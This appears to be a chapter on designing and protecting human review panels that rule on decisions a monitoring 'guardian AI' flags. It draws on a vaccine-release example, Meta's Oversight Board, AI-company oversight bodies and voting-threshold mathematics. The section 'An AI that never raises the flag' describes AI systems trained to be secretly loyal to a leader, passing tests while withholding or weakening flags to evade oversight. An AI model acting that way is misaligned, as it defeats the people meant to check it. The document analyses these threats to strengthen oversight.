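A secret ballot protects the panel less if a buyer can learn about the votes in other ways. A 9 to 0 tally, for example, reveals how every member voted. Closer tallies also help a buyer. In an example from the 2019 draft, a buyer who sees only the number of votes can capture seven members for 3.86, compared with 4 if it sees only the outcome. That saving is small, and hiding the tally would also hide disagreement that outsiders need to know about. The private judgments that reviewers record before they read the AI's report are a larger danger because they carry names. A buyer who obtained them would know whom to approach before the final vote.

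Dal Bó adds in a footnote that if the buyer has a spy who can see secret votes, it would be better to publish them, so that the public knows as much as the buyer does. A government that runs the panel's building and computer network might be able to see the votes without a spy, so a secret ballot is worth having only if the reviewers control the voting system.

### Controlling what reviewers see and what they may say

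A decision-maker who controls the case file may only need to omit information from it to capture the panel, which avoids the trail of offers that bribery leaves. AI developers already have outside reviewers, and those arrangements show how much a review depends on the terms of access.

In October 2026 METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, published a review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after its comments but kept their conclusions. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities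 were limited, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A company using its veto to suppress criticism would hardly have let this review through. But a veto can affect a review even if the company never uses it, because reviewers know about it while they write. Readers also can't learn how often a company vetoes reviews, because vetoed reviews are never published.

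The terms have since changed. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic announced on October 15 that six METR staff would get nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, and that the company would have no veto over their risk analysis. It also gave them company hardware and workspace. This greatly improves what reviewers can see, but reviewers who use the reviewed party's computers may not know who else can read their notes.

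Anthropic kept some control over what the evaluators could tell others. It redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, saying that the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. In METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

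Anthropic's reason may well be sound, and a government would have similar reasons for keeping vaccine data secret. But outsiders must then take the reviewers' word, because they can't tell an honest panel from a captured one by checking its reasoning. Any panel that works with secrets should therefore at least have the right to say that something is missing and whether its verdict depends on it.

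Reviewers also depend on insiders to tell them what to ask about. Suppose the government dismisses a scientist soon after she tells the panel about a mutation in the vaccine virus. The government says she broke the rules on classified data, but she says it punished her for answering questions.

Outsiders couldn't tell who was right, partly because the messages that would settle it would presumably be classified too. Even if the government were telling the truth, her colleagues would probably tell the panel less if they didn't know which conversations could get them fired. They would need a written rule, in force before any dispute, allowing them to answer the panel's questions without asking their superiors.

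### An AI that never raises the flag

Because the panel sees only what the AI flags, a government that controls the AI can leave the reviewers honest, well informed and idle.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes two ways this could happen. In the first, a head of state openly insists that government AI systems put his instructions first, perhaps during a war or a pandemic, when few people want to argue about safeguards. This can look innocuous, as in one of Forethought's scenarios, where developers train military robots to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first when the two conflict.

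Second, the chief executive of an AI company could order its AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors. The loyal systems could behave perfectly in tests. Forethought expects such loyalties to become harder to detect if AI systems do most of the development work, and if the auditors' AI is weaker than the company's.

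Forethought writes about coups and doesn't discuss escalation to panels, but it seems to follow that a guardian AI loyal to the head of government would not flag his orders, or would flag them with a brief so weak that reviewers dismissed it. It could also flag his rivals' decisions and tie them up in hearings. Nobody would notice the missing flags from the total. In the running example, the AI flags about 110 decisions in 10,000, so holding back two or three flags on the orders that mattered most to him would hardly change that number.

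Forethought's remedies include auditing models, their training data and the code used in training, securing the systems even against senior executives, and buying military AI from several providers. For a guardian AI, the last remedy would mean letting any of three AIs from different companies send a decision to the panel. A secret loyalty planted at one company wouldn't automatically appear in the others' models, although leading models share many mistakes, as the earlier comparisons showed. Using three AIs would also produce more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 1% of sound decisions and their mistakes are unrelated, the panel would get about 300 false flags instead of 100, and only about one flag in thirty would be right.

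A panel could also review cases that the AI hasn't flagged, for example when an official asks it to. This would help most in an organization that still employs many people. If AI systems replace the staff, as Forethought fears, there may be nobody left to request a review.

### A verdict without force

A government that loses the vote can withdraw the order and submit a slightly different one. If a panel blocked 90% of catastrophic decisions and judged each submission independently, a catastrophic decision submitted up to five times would have a 41% chance of passing. With the same nine reviewers the chance would be lower, because most of them would repeat their first answer. The government could also leave seats empty until the panel can't vote, if the default outcome suits it, or declare an emergency in which the panel's rules don't apply.

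A powerful decision-maker might ignore the panel's verdict and go ahead. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's leaders allegedly overruled safety staff whose recommendation wasn't binding. A panel's block is formally binding, but it works only if someone refuses to open the vaccine warehouse. Until now, that has been a person, who might hesitate to break the law. If AI systems that obey the head of government run the warehouse, the trucks and the clinics, the verdict has no effect unless those systems check for it before they act. Forethought notes that a leader acting alone can't remove a technically enforced restriction. For instance, the vaccine stocks could stay locked until the panel releases a code that the government doesn't have.

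## Who should choose, pay and remove the reviewers?

A government that picks the reviewers has little need to bribe them, because it can appoint people who already agree with it, reappoint the helpful ones and cut the funding of a panel that causes trouble. Much of a panel's independence therefore depends on rules about appointment, funding and dismissal that are set before the AI flags its first decision.

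### Four ways to choose

| Who chooses | Route of capture it closes | Route it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision-maker | None | Choosing for obedience | Legitimacy |
| Several rival bodies | One party filling most of the seats | Deals between the bodies | Speed, and members who act as advocates |
| Sitting members | Later governments choosing their own reviewers | The first appointments | Variety, and no outside correction |
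| A lot, drawn from a qualified pool after the flag | Choosing or buying reviewers for this case in advance | Defining who is qualified | Uneven competence, and verdicts that depend on luck |

A minister can appoint the panel himself within hours. He may well choose competent people, since he too will suffer if the vaccine turns into a new disease. But if they approve its release, people who already doubted him will have little reason to stop.

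If three rival bodies choose three members each, none of them can supply the five votes needed to allow the release. International arbitration, where each side usually names one arbitrator and a third presides, shows the drawback. The arbitrator Albert Jan van den Berg examined about 150 investment disputes and found 34 dissents, nearly all by the arbitrator whom the losing side had appointed. The dissenters may have been sincere, since each side picks someone likely to see things its way, but the presiding arbitrator still settles most of the disputed cases. On a panel with three government members and three opposition members, the other three would settle most of them.

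Sitting members can also choose their successors, which keeps later governments out of the selection. But people tend to choose people like themselves, so a panel that began with a shared blind spot will probably keep it, and nobody outside can correct it. Whoever picked the first members also has a lasting influence.

### Drawing lots after the flag

In the fourth century BC, Athens chose its jurors by lot on the morning of the trial. It enrolled about 6,000 citizens over the age of 30 each year, without testing their knowledge of the law. The *Constitution of the Athenians*, a treatise from Aristotle's school, describes how those who turned up put name tickets into boxes, and how an allotment machine and further draws determined who would serve and in which court. A major public case usually had about 500 jurors, who voted by secret ballot the same day. A rich litigant couldn't know whom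 to bribe until the trial was about to begin, and then had less than a day to do it.

A much smaller pool would still give a panel some of this protection. Suppose that 60 people are qualified and the minister has secretly won over 12 of them. The probability that at least five of nine people drawn at random are his is

Σ C(12,k) × C(48,9−k) / C(60,9), for k = 5 to 9,

which is about 1%. If he has won over 20 of the 60, it is 13%, and he needs 30 for an even chance. On a panel whose members he already knows, five would be enough to make him certain.

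Choosing reviewers by lot protects them less once the names are drawn. An Athenian jury decided within hours, but a panel needs days, which leaves more time for someone to pressure its members. The nine names should stay secret until the verdict, provided they can also be kept from the government.

When reviewers honestly disagree, drawing lots also makes the outcome depend partly on luck. If 36 of the 60 would block the release and 24 would allow it, a random nine would allow it in 25% of draws. A fresh draw for each revised order would give the government more chances to win, so the same nine people should hear every version.

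People can defeat a random draw without tampering with it if they can choose or narrow the pool. Most American federal courts assign cases to judges at random, but the court in Waco, Texas, had only one judge, Alan Albright, so anyone who filed a patent suit there knew who would hear it. By 2021 he was receiving nearly a quarter of the country's new patent suits. In July 2022 the district's chief judge ordered the court to spread Waco's patent cases among a dozen judges. A government could be just as sure of who will review a decision if it defined "qualified" so narrowly that only scientists from its own laboratory were eligible.

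### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board, which decides whether particular posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads stay up, is the best-documented body that a powerful company pays to overrule it. The board had 20 members in July 2026, according to its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). Meta created it after the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal and accusations that Facebook had contributed to the massacre of the Rohingya in Myanmar.

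Meta chose the Oversight Board's first co-chairs and then picked the other founding members jointly with them. Under the Board's charter (Oversight Board, 2023), a committee of members now selects candidates, and the trustees who hold the Board's money formally appoint them. Members can serve up to three terms of three years each. Their pay can't depend on how they decide, and the trustees can remove them for breaking the code of conduct but not for their decisions about content.

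The Oversight Board's bylaws (2025) automatically grant another term to members who want one and have fulfilled their contracts, so nobody can threaten to withhold renewal because of a ruling. But Meta selects the trustees, and the trustees decide on removals. The code also disqualifies anyone over a matter that "creates a reputational risk to the board or its mission", which a hostile trustee could stretch to cover a member who merely annoyed Meta.

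Facebook's *Oversight Board Trust* (2019), the founding agreement, makes the trust irrevocable, so Meta can't respond to a ruling it dislikes by taking back money it has already paid. But the agreement places no general duty on Meta to add more. Under the bylaws, Meta decides how much to give in future using the trust's annual reports on how well the Board is working.

Meta's funding of its Oversight Board shows why that discretion matters. In 2024 Meta committed at least $30 million a year for three years, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026). Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* later reported that Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly, planned further cuts for 2027 and 2028, and might stop paying after that. Staff expected another round of layoffs, and Meta was referring fewer cases to the Board.

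On May 28, 2026, Meta's Oversight Board announced new funding that would secure its work through 2028. Carozza's *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* presents this as a renewed commitment. The sum was $13 million, according to heise online's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars*, which is less than half of what Meta had promised for a single year in 2024. The Board's members know that Meta will decide what happens after 2028.

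#### What binds Meta

For a standard case, the Board's staff assign five members at random, including at least one from the region the post mainly affects. All five must vote, and their names stay secret. Before the decision becomes final, a majority of the whole Board can send the case to a new panel. Meta must carry out the decision within seven days unless that would break the law. It doesn't have to follow recommendations about its general policies, but it must respond to them publicly within 60 days.

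A guardian AI's panel would need several things that the Board lacks. Escalation pauses a decision, but Meta's original decision about a post stands while the Board deliberates. A standard case can take 90 days and an urgent one 30. Meta can refuse the Board's requests for information, for example if it considers the information unnecessary or has privacy concerns, and it maintains the software in which members read their cases. It also excludes some subjects from review, including private messages, WhatsApp and Marketplace posts.

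#### The record and the critics

By July 2026 the Oversight Board had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), both members of the Board, report in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that Meta adopted roughly 75% of the recommendations wholly or in part, by the Board's own count. Turner (2026), writing for Meta in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, reports that the company had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025. If the same share applies to them, Meta accepted about 245 at least partly and turned down about 80. The 75% figure doesn't show how much Meta left out of the recommendations it adopted in part, or how many of the changes it would have made anyway.

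Meta has obeyed every binding decision by its Oversight Board, according to Yoshino's account in Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino (2026), *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?*. The hardest test was a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents. The Board ordered Meta to remove it, although members feared that he would block Facebook or shut down the country's internet. Meta removed the video but declined the Board's advisory recommendation to suspend his accounts for at least six months, so whether a decision was binding affected what Meta did even when it had most to lose.

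Yoshino thinks the recommendations have changed Meta more than the binding decisions have, because many of those decisions concerned posts that Meta had plainly mishandled and nobody there wanted to defend the mistakes. That is encouraging for advisory bodies that have years to persuade a company, but a vaccine panel has perhaps two weeks to stop a single decision.

Critics object that Meta's Oversight Board is expensive and hears a tiny share of disputes. It spent $30 million a year and made about 33 decisions, or roughly $900,000 per decision, though the money also paid for its recommendations. Kate Klonick, a law professor who followed the Board's creation from inside the company, calls the second complaint misguided, because Meta readily reverses simple errors and the recommendations can affect everyone. Her argument works for content rules, which apply to millions of posts, but it wouldn't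 excuse a panel that missed one catastrophic order.

Others call the Board toothless. Nossel, a Board member, concedes in *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* that its powers are "sharply limited", but argues that this strengthens the case for real oversight. An article in Just Security favors independent boards but counts the Board's creation by the company as one of its flaws. The co-chairs reply in *Why Don't All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) that Facebook could not fire them for unwelcome decisions and that Meta has kept its promise to carry out their decisions. This doesn't answer the worry about renewal, since a company can keep that promise and still let the funding run out.

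The Board is now looking for work beyond Meta and published an open letter to AI companies on October 1, 2026, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (Oversight Board, 2026). A second paying customer would make it less dependent on Meta. *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* (Bell, 2026) reports that no other company had publicly shown interest by July. Klonick says other platforms considered similar boards and decided their reputations weren't bad enough to need one.

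### Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's committee

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a body meant to restrain the company on safety. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the company's directors, and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee reviews the company's models.

| | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI's committee |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The company's board chose the first trustees (2023); trustees now choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic" (by 2026) | OpenAI's board chose four of its own directors (September 2024) |
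| Removal | One-year terms; a large enough majority of stockholders can change the trust without its consent (2023) | The board decides who sits on its committees (2024) |
| Information | Notice of certain major company actions (2023) | Briefings from management on safety tests (September 2024); the chair may attend the for-profit company's board meetings (October 2025) |
| Power over a release | Indirect, through the directors it elects | Can delay a release (September 2024) or halt it (October 2025) |

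Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published in 2023, describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company. They are meant to focus on long-range issues and stay out of everyday business. In 2026 Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust now made up a majority of the board.

That majority was fragile because one of the trust's seats was empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that, on October 7, 2026, the trust could elect four of the seven directors but only three of those seats were filled. The board therefore had three directors elected by the trust and three others, and the chief executive could break a tie.

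The company then filed to sell shares to the public. Under its October 26 filing, the seven founders would hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a single special share, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. So the trust can restrain outside investors who want faster profits much better than it can restrain the founders, who would make the decision if a guardian AI flagged a release.

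The trust's direct powers are unclear. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reported on October 22 that the trust can stop company decisions, while Anthropic's 2023 account gives the trust only a right to be notified of some of them. The agreement that would settle the question isn't public. Yoshino and Lemos complain of "near-total opacity" and criticise the one-year terms, which give a trustee little security if her colleagues or the company no longer want her.

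OpenAI's committee has the more relevant power, because it can stop a particular model. But heise online's *OpenAI founds independent body* pointed out in September 2024 that all four members also sat on the company's board, which made it unclear how they were independent. The attorneys general of California and Delaware partly addressed this in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. Their agreements put the committee under the nonprofit that controls the company and kept the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, off the for-profit company's board. The following month Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped a release, so outsiders can't tell whether it has used its power.

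### Drug trials and reviewers who can only advise

In large clinical trials, a monitoring board of outside doctors and statisticians reviews the results while the trial is running. The company that sponsors the trial usually appoints and pays the board's members, who can recommend stopping the trial but cannot order it. This arrangement gives the board little structural independence.

Review can still work when the company under review pays the reviewers. In December 2006, the safety board monitoring a trial of Pfizer's heart drug torcetrapib reported 82 deaths among patients taking it with a standard drug, compared with 51 among those taking the standard drug alone. Pfizer had spent about $800 million on torcetrapib, but it immediately stopped the trial, which had about 15,000 patients.

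Several features make up for the board's lack of power. Members see which patients received the drug, while the sponsor's staff normally don't, so the company can't prepare a slanted account of the interim results. The board and the sponsor usually agree beforehand on how strong the evidence must be before the board recommends stopping the trial. A company that continued after such a recommendation would have to justify its decision to regulators and to the lawyers of any patient who died.

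It also helps if somebody besides the sponsor receives the board's findings. In March 2021 the board for AstraZeneca's American vaccine trial worried that the company had announced results based on outdated data. It wrote to the company and to the US agencies supporting the trial, one of which made the concern public overnight. Within days AstraZeneca revised its estimate of the vaccine's efficacy from 79% to 76%.

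A vaccine panel could copy a trial board's direct access to data, threshold set in advance and second recipient. It couldn't copy the threat of regulatory action, because the regulators work for the government whose order the panel reviews. The panel therefore needs a binding vote, although a trial board can manage with advice.

### Dismissal before the case is over

An American panel would need more than a law against firing its members. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court let Congress protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal without good cause, and Congress gave similar protection to officials at many other agencies. In March 2025 President Trump fired Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter without claiming misconduct or neglect. A lower court ordered the commission to take her back. On September 22, 2025, the Supreme Court voted 6 to 3 to let the dismissal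 take effect while it considered whether her protection was constitutional.

The Court had done the same in May for members of two other agencies, though it suggested that the Federal Reserve was a special case. In October it let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to fire, stay in office until it could hear her case.

For a panel that has to vote within two weeks, such interim orders matter more than the final rulings, because a reviewer who wins back her seat a year later will have missed the vote. A better protection is to choose replacements by lot. The government then has less to gain from removing a reviewer it dislikes, because it can't choose her successor, who may be just as stubborn.

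### A panel for the vaccine order

In the following design, rival bodies nominate the reviewers and a lottery chooses among them. A science academy, the country's senior judges and the legislature (voting by a two-thirds majority) are each responsible for three of the panel's nine seats. They keep a list of seven candidates for each seat, 63 people in all. When the AI raises a flag, a random draw picks one candidate from each list.

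| Feature | Choice | Reason | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Two specialists in viral evolution, an epidemiologist, a vaccine-trial doctor and an expert in testing AI systems | Someone can check each main part of the AI's argument | They may share their fields' mistakes |
| Outsiders | A judge, an accident investigator, an auditor and a disaster-relief manager | They have weighed evidence in other fields | They may defer to the specialists |
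| Nationality | Three of the nine from abroad, from different countries | The government has less hold over their careers, and the virus could cross borders | Secrecy, and pressure from their own governments |
| Terms | One term of six years, with a third of the pool replaced every two years | Nobody has to please anyone to be reappointed | Experienced members leave, and some will want a job afterwards |
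| Pay | A fixed yearly retainer from a fund that holds ten years' money | No verdict can change it | Somebody must keep refilling the fund |
| Conflicts | No money from the government, vaccine makers or the AI's developer for three years before or after serving | It rules out the most obvious rewards | It excludes many of the people who know most |
| Removal | Only for misconduct, by the senior judges, and never during a case | A bad week for the government can't cost a reviewer her seat | A compromised member may vote before anyone can remove her |

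If the minister controlled all of the legislature's lists, he would have three votes and need two more for a majority. With a single draw from a common pool, controlling a third of the names would give him a majority in about 13% of cases, as in the earlier example. To be certain of five votes before the draw, he would have to win over all seven candidates for each of five seats, or 35 people. The lists are short because few people are qualified for some of the seats, which also makes those seats easier to target.

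The specialists have a majority of one, so they can settle a purely technical question if they agree. If one of them disagrees with the others, the outsiders' votes can decide the outcome. Each candidate should first have to judge old cases with known answers, which would keep out people who do little better than chance. Whoever chooses the test cases will have some influence over who qualifies.

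The foreign members would not represent their countries. Facebook's *Capturing Feedback* (2019) reports that many people the company consulted before setting up the Oversight Board gave similar advice, stressing that "the board is not a parliament". A foreign virologist would still be under pressure if her own country were short of vaccine or wanted the experiment tried elsewhere first. The government would also have to show her secret data, and it will probably resist this rule more than any other.

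A retainer of $40,000 for each of the 63 candidates would cost about $2.5 million a year, or $25 million for ten years, excluding staff and laboratories. Each year the government would pay for the tenth year ahead. If it stopped paying, the fund would last another nine years, longer than most ministers stay in office. Meta's top-ups protect the Oversight Board for much shorter periods. Candidates shouldn't be paid extra for each day of hearings, because that would reward them for delay.

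The conflict rule is stricter than Meta's about shares, because the vaccine reviewers couldn't hold any in the companies concerned. Members of Meta's Oversight Board may own Meta shares, and have to disclose them only if the holding is at least 5% of a class of shares or a significant part of the member's wealth. Meta's code is stricter about lawsuits and disqualifies anyone who is suing the company. This design would admit a scientist who has fought the government in court, as long as she has no money at stake and would accept good evidence that the vaccine was safe. Few people study self-spreading vaccines, and most of those who do have grants or reputations that depend on the technology. Researchers with such a stake should give evidence and answer the panel's questions, but not vote.

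Neither the government nor the AI should run the draw. The government could rig its computer to pick the most obedient candidates, and an AI that had studied all 63 candidates could pick those most likely to accept its arguments. It is safer to throw dice in front of one witness from each of the three bodies, though the witnesses would then know the nine names that the minister wants to learn.

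## How many reviewers must sit, and how many must agree?

A government that can't choose, bribe or dismiss the nine reviewers may still get its vaccine released if the rules make the release hard to block, or if too few reviewers turn up to vote. The *blocking threshold* is the number of votes needed to stop a flagged decision, and the *quorum* is the minimum number of reviewers who must take part for a verdict to count.

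### What each extra vote costs

Suppose that each of the nine reviewers votes to block 80% of catastrophic decisions and 30% of sound ones, and that their errors are independent. The probability that at least k of them vote to block a catastrophic decision is

Σ C(9,j) × 0.8^j × 0.2^(9−j), for j = k to 9.

For a sound decision, 0.3 replaces 0.8 and 0.7 replaces 0.2. The last two columns of the table add up the errors over the running example's 110 flags, 10 of which are right. Each mistaken block counts as 1, and each missed catastrophe counts as 10 or 100.

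| Votes needed to block | Catastrophic decisions blocked | Sound decisions blocked | Total cost if a missed catastrophe counts as 10 | Total cost if it counts as 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.97% | 54% | 54 | 54 |
| 4 | 99.7% | 27% | 27 | 30 |
| 5 | 98% | 10% | 12 | 29 |
| 6 | 91% | 2.5% | 11 | 88 |
| 7 | 74% | 0.4% | 27 | 262 |
| 8 | 44% | 0.04% | 56 | 564 |
| 9 | 13% | 0.002% | 87 | 866 |

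Giving the AI a veto would result in a loss of 100 in either column, because it would block all 100 sound decisions. If a missed catastrophe counts as 100, a panel that needs seven votes to block does worse than letting the AI decide without a panel.

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied this trade-off in organizations that screen proposals. They called an organization a "hierarchy" if everyone must approve a proposal, and a "polyarchy" if one approval is enough. A hierarchy lets few bad proposals through but rejects many good ones, and a polyarchy does the reverse. If all nine reviewers had to approve the vaccine, one vote could block it, and the panel would stop 96% of sound decisions. If one approval were enough, blocking it would take all nine votes, as in the last row of the table. A committee with a threshold between these extremes can do better than either.

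### Finding the best threshold

The best threshold depends on how likely the flag is to be right and how much worse one error is than the other. Let O be the odds that a flag is right, before anyone votes, and let C be the cost of a missed catastrophe divided by the cost of a mistaken block. Each reviewer votes to block a catastrophic decision with probability p and a sound one with probability q. If k of n reviewers vote to block, the panel should block when

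O × C × (p/q)^k × ((1 − p)/(1 − q))^(n − k) ≥ 1.

With p = 0.8 and q = 0.3, each vote to block multiplies the odds of a catastrophe by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. Each vote to allow multiplies them by 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. Taking logarithms and solving for k gives

k ≥ [n × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) − ln(O × C)] / ln[p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p))],

which for nine such reviewers is (11.27 − ln(O × C)) / 2.23.

At odds of 1 to 10, a cost ratio of 100 makes O × C equal to 10, so k must be at least 4.02 and five votes are best. With a cost ratio of 10, O × C is 1, so k must be at least 5.05 and six votes are best. Both cost ratios are just below the point where one fewer vote would be better. Four votes become better than five above about 104, and five become better than six above about 11. The cost ratio has to rise about ninefold to justify lowering the threshold by one vote, so a rough estimate of it is good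 enough.

In the vaccine case, a mistaken block would lead to 40,000 deaths. A new disease that killed 4 million people would be 100 times as bad. If the reviewers start from odds of 1 to 10 of a new disease, five of the nine should have to vote to block the release. Five votes should still be needed if they start from the AI's lower estimate of a 2% chance. If the disease would kill 40 million, three votes should be enough at odds of 1 to 10, even though the other six reviewers would think the release was safe.

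### When reviewers err together

The formula assumes independent errors, which a real panel won't have. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, work out what happens without that assumption. In their model, each member's leaning is

√s × W + √(1 − s) × ε,

where W is a random influence that all members share, ε is a random influence that affects only one of them, and s is the correlation between any two members' leanings. A member whose leaning passes a cutoff votes one way, and otherwise she votes the other way.

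The figures below apply this model to the nine reviewers, each of whom still blocks 80% of catastrophic decisions and 30% of sound ones. With s = 0.5, the correlation between their errors is about 0.3, the value used earlier for this kind of panel.

| Votes needed to block | Catastrophic decisions blocked | Sound decisions blocked | Total cost if a missed catastrophe counts as 10 | Total cost if it counts as 100 |
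|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 74% | 75 | 84 |
| 2 | 97% | 57% | 59 | 84 |
| 4 | 91% | 33% | 42 | 121 |
| 5 | 86% | 25% | 38 | 160 |
| 6 | 80% | 17% | 37 | 216 |
| 7 | 72% | 11% | 40 | 296 |
| 9 | 40% | 3% | 62 | 600 |

If a missed catastrophe is given a weight of 10, the best threshold for a nine-person panel is six votes to block, whether reviewers err independently or tend to err together. The panel makes more than three times as many serious errors when they tend to err together, though. At a weight of 100, the best threshold is five votes if reviewers err independently, but only one or two if they tend to err together. This is because the stakes at that weight favor blocking by ten to one before anyone votes. Five independent votes to allow outweigh that even against four votes to block, but when reviewers tend to err together, it takes eight or nine.

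The whole panel is also much less useful here. At best, its loss is 84, compared with 100 for an AI veto and 29 for nine independent reviewers. Adding members wouldn't help much. By Li and Hai's formula for very large committees, thousands of such reviewers deciding by simple majority would still miss 12% of catastrophes and block 23% of sound decisions.

The best threshold depends on how the errors arise. If all nine reviewers repeat the same source in 30% of cases and judge independently in the rest, their error correlation is also 0.3, but the best threshold at a cost ratio of 100 is still five votes. A designer who knows only the correlation should therefore respond to the "one or two votes" result by choosing four votes instead of five, not by letting any single reviewer stop a government.

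Li and Hai tested their method on 174,384 votes they collected from 28 language models, which had to approve or reject factual claims, solutions to math problems, computer programs and answers to trick questions. They used half of the items to estimate how often each model erred and how often models erred together, then chose thresholds and tried them on the other half. Simple majority voting had an average loss of 60.3. Choosing the threshold by the loss from each error, while assuming that models erred independently, reduced the average to 52.5. Accounting for correlations reduced it to 50.8. More than four fifths of the improvement therefore came from weighing the losses from errors, which a panel can do without measuring any correlation.

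That division of the gain may not hold for a guardian AI's panel. Li and Hai tried values of O × C from 0.25 to 4, whereas a cost ratio of 100 gives 10, and the tables above suggest that correlation matters more as the stakes become more lopsided. Their correlations also describe models, so they don't carry over to people. Models from different families had leanings correlated at about 0.6, and repeated answers from the same model were nearly identical. Testers could use the same method to estimate these quantities for people from the planted cases described earlier, but only for the kinds of mistake they thought to plant.

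People who know the threshold can also adjust their votes to it, which the models could not do because Li and Hai assembled their committees from votes already recorded.

### Why requiring unanimity can backfire

In *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued that requiring jurors to agree unanimously can lead them to convict more innocent people, even though the rule seems to protect the innocent. Their reasoning starts from the fact that a juror's vote matters only if it changes the verdict.

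Suppose that the vaccine is blocked only if all nine reviewers vote to block it, and that one of them thinks it is probably safe. Her vote makes a difference only if the other eight vote to block. If they vote honestly, their eight votes multiply the odds of a catastrophe by (0.8/0.3)^8, or about 2,557, which turns odds of 1 to 10 into odds of 256 to 1. Her own assessment lowers the odds to 73 to 1. She should therefore vote to block, against her own judgment, because whenever her vote matters, she is almost certainly wrong about the vaccine.

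But her colleagues can reason the same way, and if they do, she can no longer interpret their votes as she did. In the equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing strategy, reviewers who see danger always vote to block. Those who see no danger vote to block just often enough that a colleague who also sees none is indifferent between the two votes. With these figures and a cost ratio of 10, reviewers who see no danger vote to block 73% of the time.

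| Rule and behavior | Catastrophic decisions blocked | Sound decisions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nine votes to block, honest voting | 13% | 0.002% |
| Nine votes to block, strategic voting | 60% | 15% |
| Six votes to block, honest voting | 91% | 2.5% |

When reviewers vote strategically, the unanimity rule produces more errors of both kinds than the six-vote rule. The six-vote rule also gives reviewers no reason to misrepresent their views. Under that rule, a reviewer's vote decides the outcome only when five others vote to block and three vote to allow, and the case is then so evenly balanced that her own judgment should settle it.

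Requiring all nine reviewers to agree before permitting a release would be more dangerous than requiring all nine to agree before blocking one. A reviewer who saw danger might vote to permit the release, reasoning that eight colleagues can't all be wrong. In the same model, 18% of catastrophic decisions would pass, compared with almost none if reviewers voted honestly.

#### What people do in experiments

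Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the theory on groups of three and six people. Each person saw a private clue about which of two possibilities was true, and the group then voted by majority or unanimity rule. As Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted, many people in the unanimity groups voted to "convict" even when their own clue pointed to innocence. But the groups convicted the innocent less often under unanimity than under majority rule, which contradicts the theory's most important prediction.

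Mistakes are the likely explanation. One mistaken vote to acquit prevents a unanimous conviction, while a majority can still convict despite it. Guarnaschelli and colleagues could account for both results with a model in which people choose the better option more often than the worse one, but not always. Mistakes would have the same effect on the vaccine panel. If each reviewer who meant to block voted to allow by mistake 5% of the time, strategic voters would stop about 9% of sound decisions instead of 15%. They would also stop fewer catastrophes, 38% instead of 60%, so the experiment doesn't support unanimity as a way to prevent disasters.

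Some of the groups held a straw poll before the binding vote, which let members see one another's views. Discussion changes the argument because a reviewer no longer has to guess what her colleagues know from the fact that her vote is pivotal. Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, shows that jurors with similar aims can then report their impressions honestly, pool them and vote on the result. He also points out that when a real jury can't agree, the result is a mistrial, not an acquittal, and another jury may hear the case. A juror's vote then matters both when all the others want to convict and when all the others want to acquit, so she has less reason to assume the defendant is guilty.

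Researchers disagree about whether requiring unanimity makes people talk more honestly. In *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002), Feddersen says that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought". But members of some laboratory groups told each other the truth more often and paid more attention to what others said when they all had to agree. Under majority rule, each member can leave the responsibility to somebody else.

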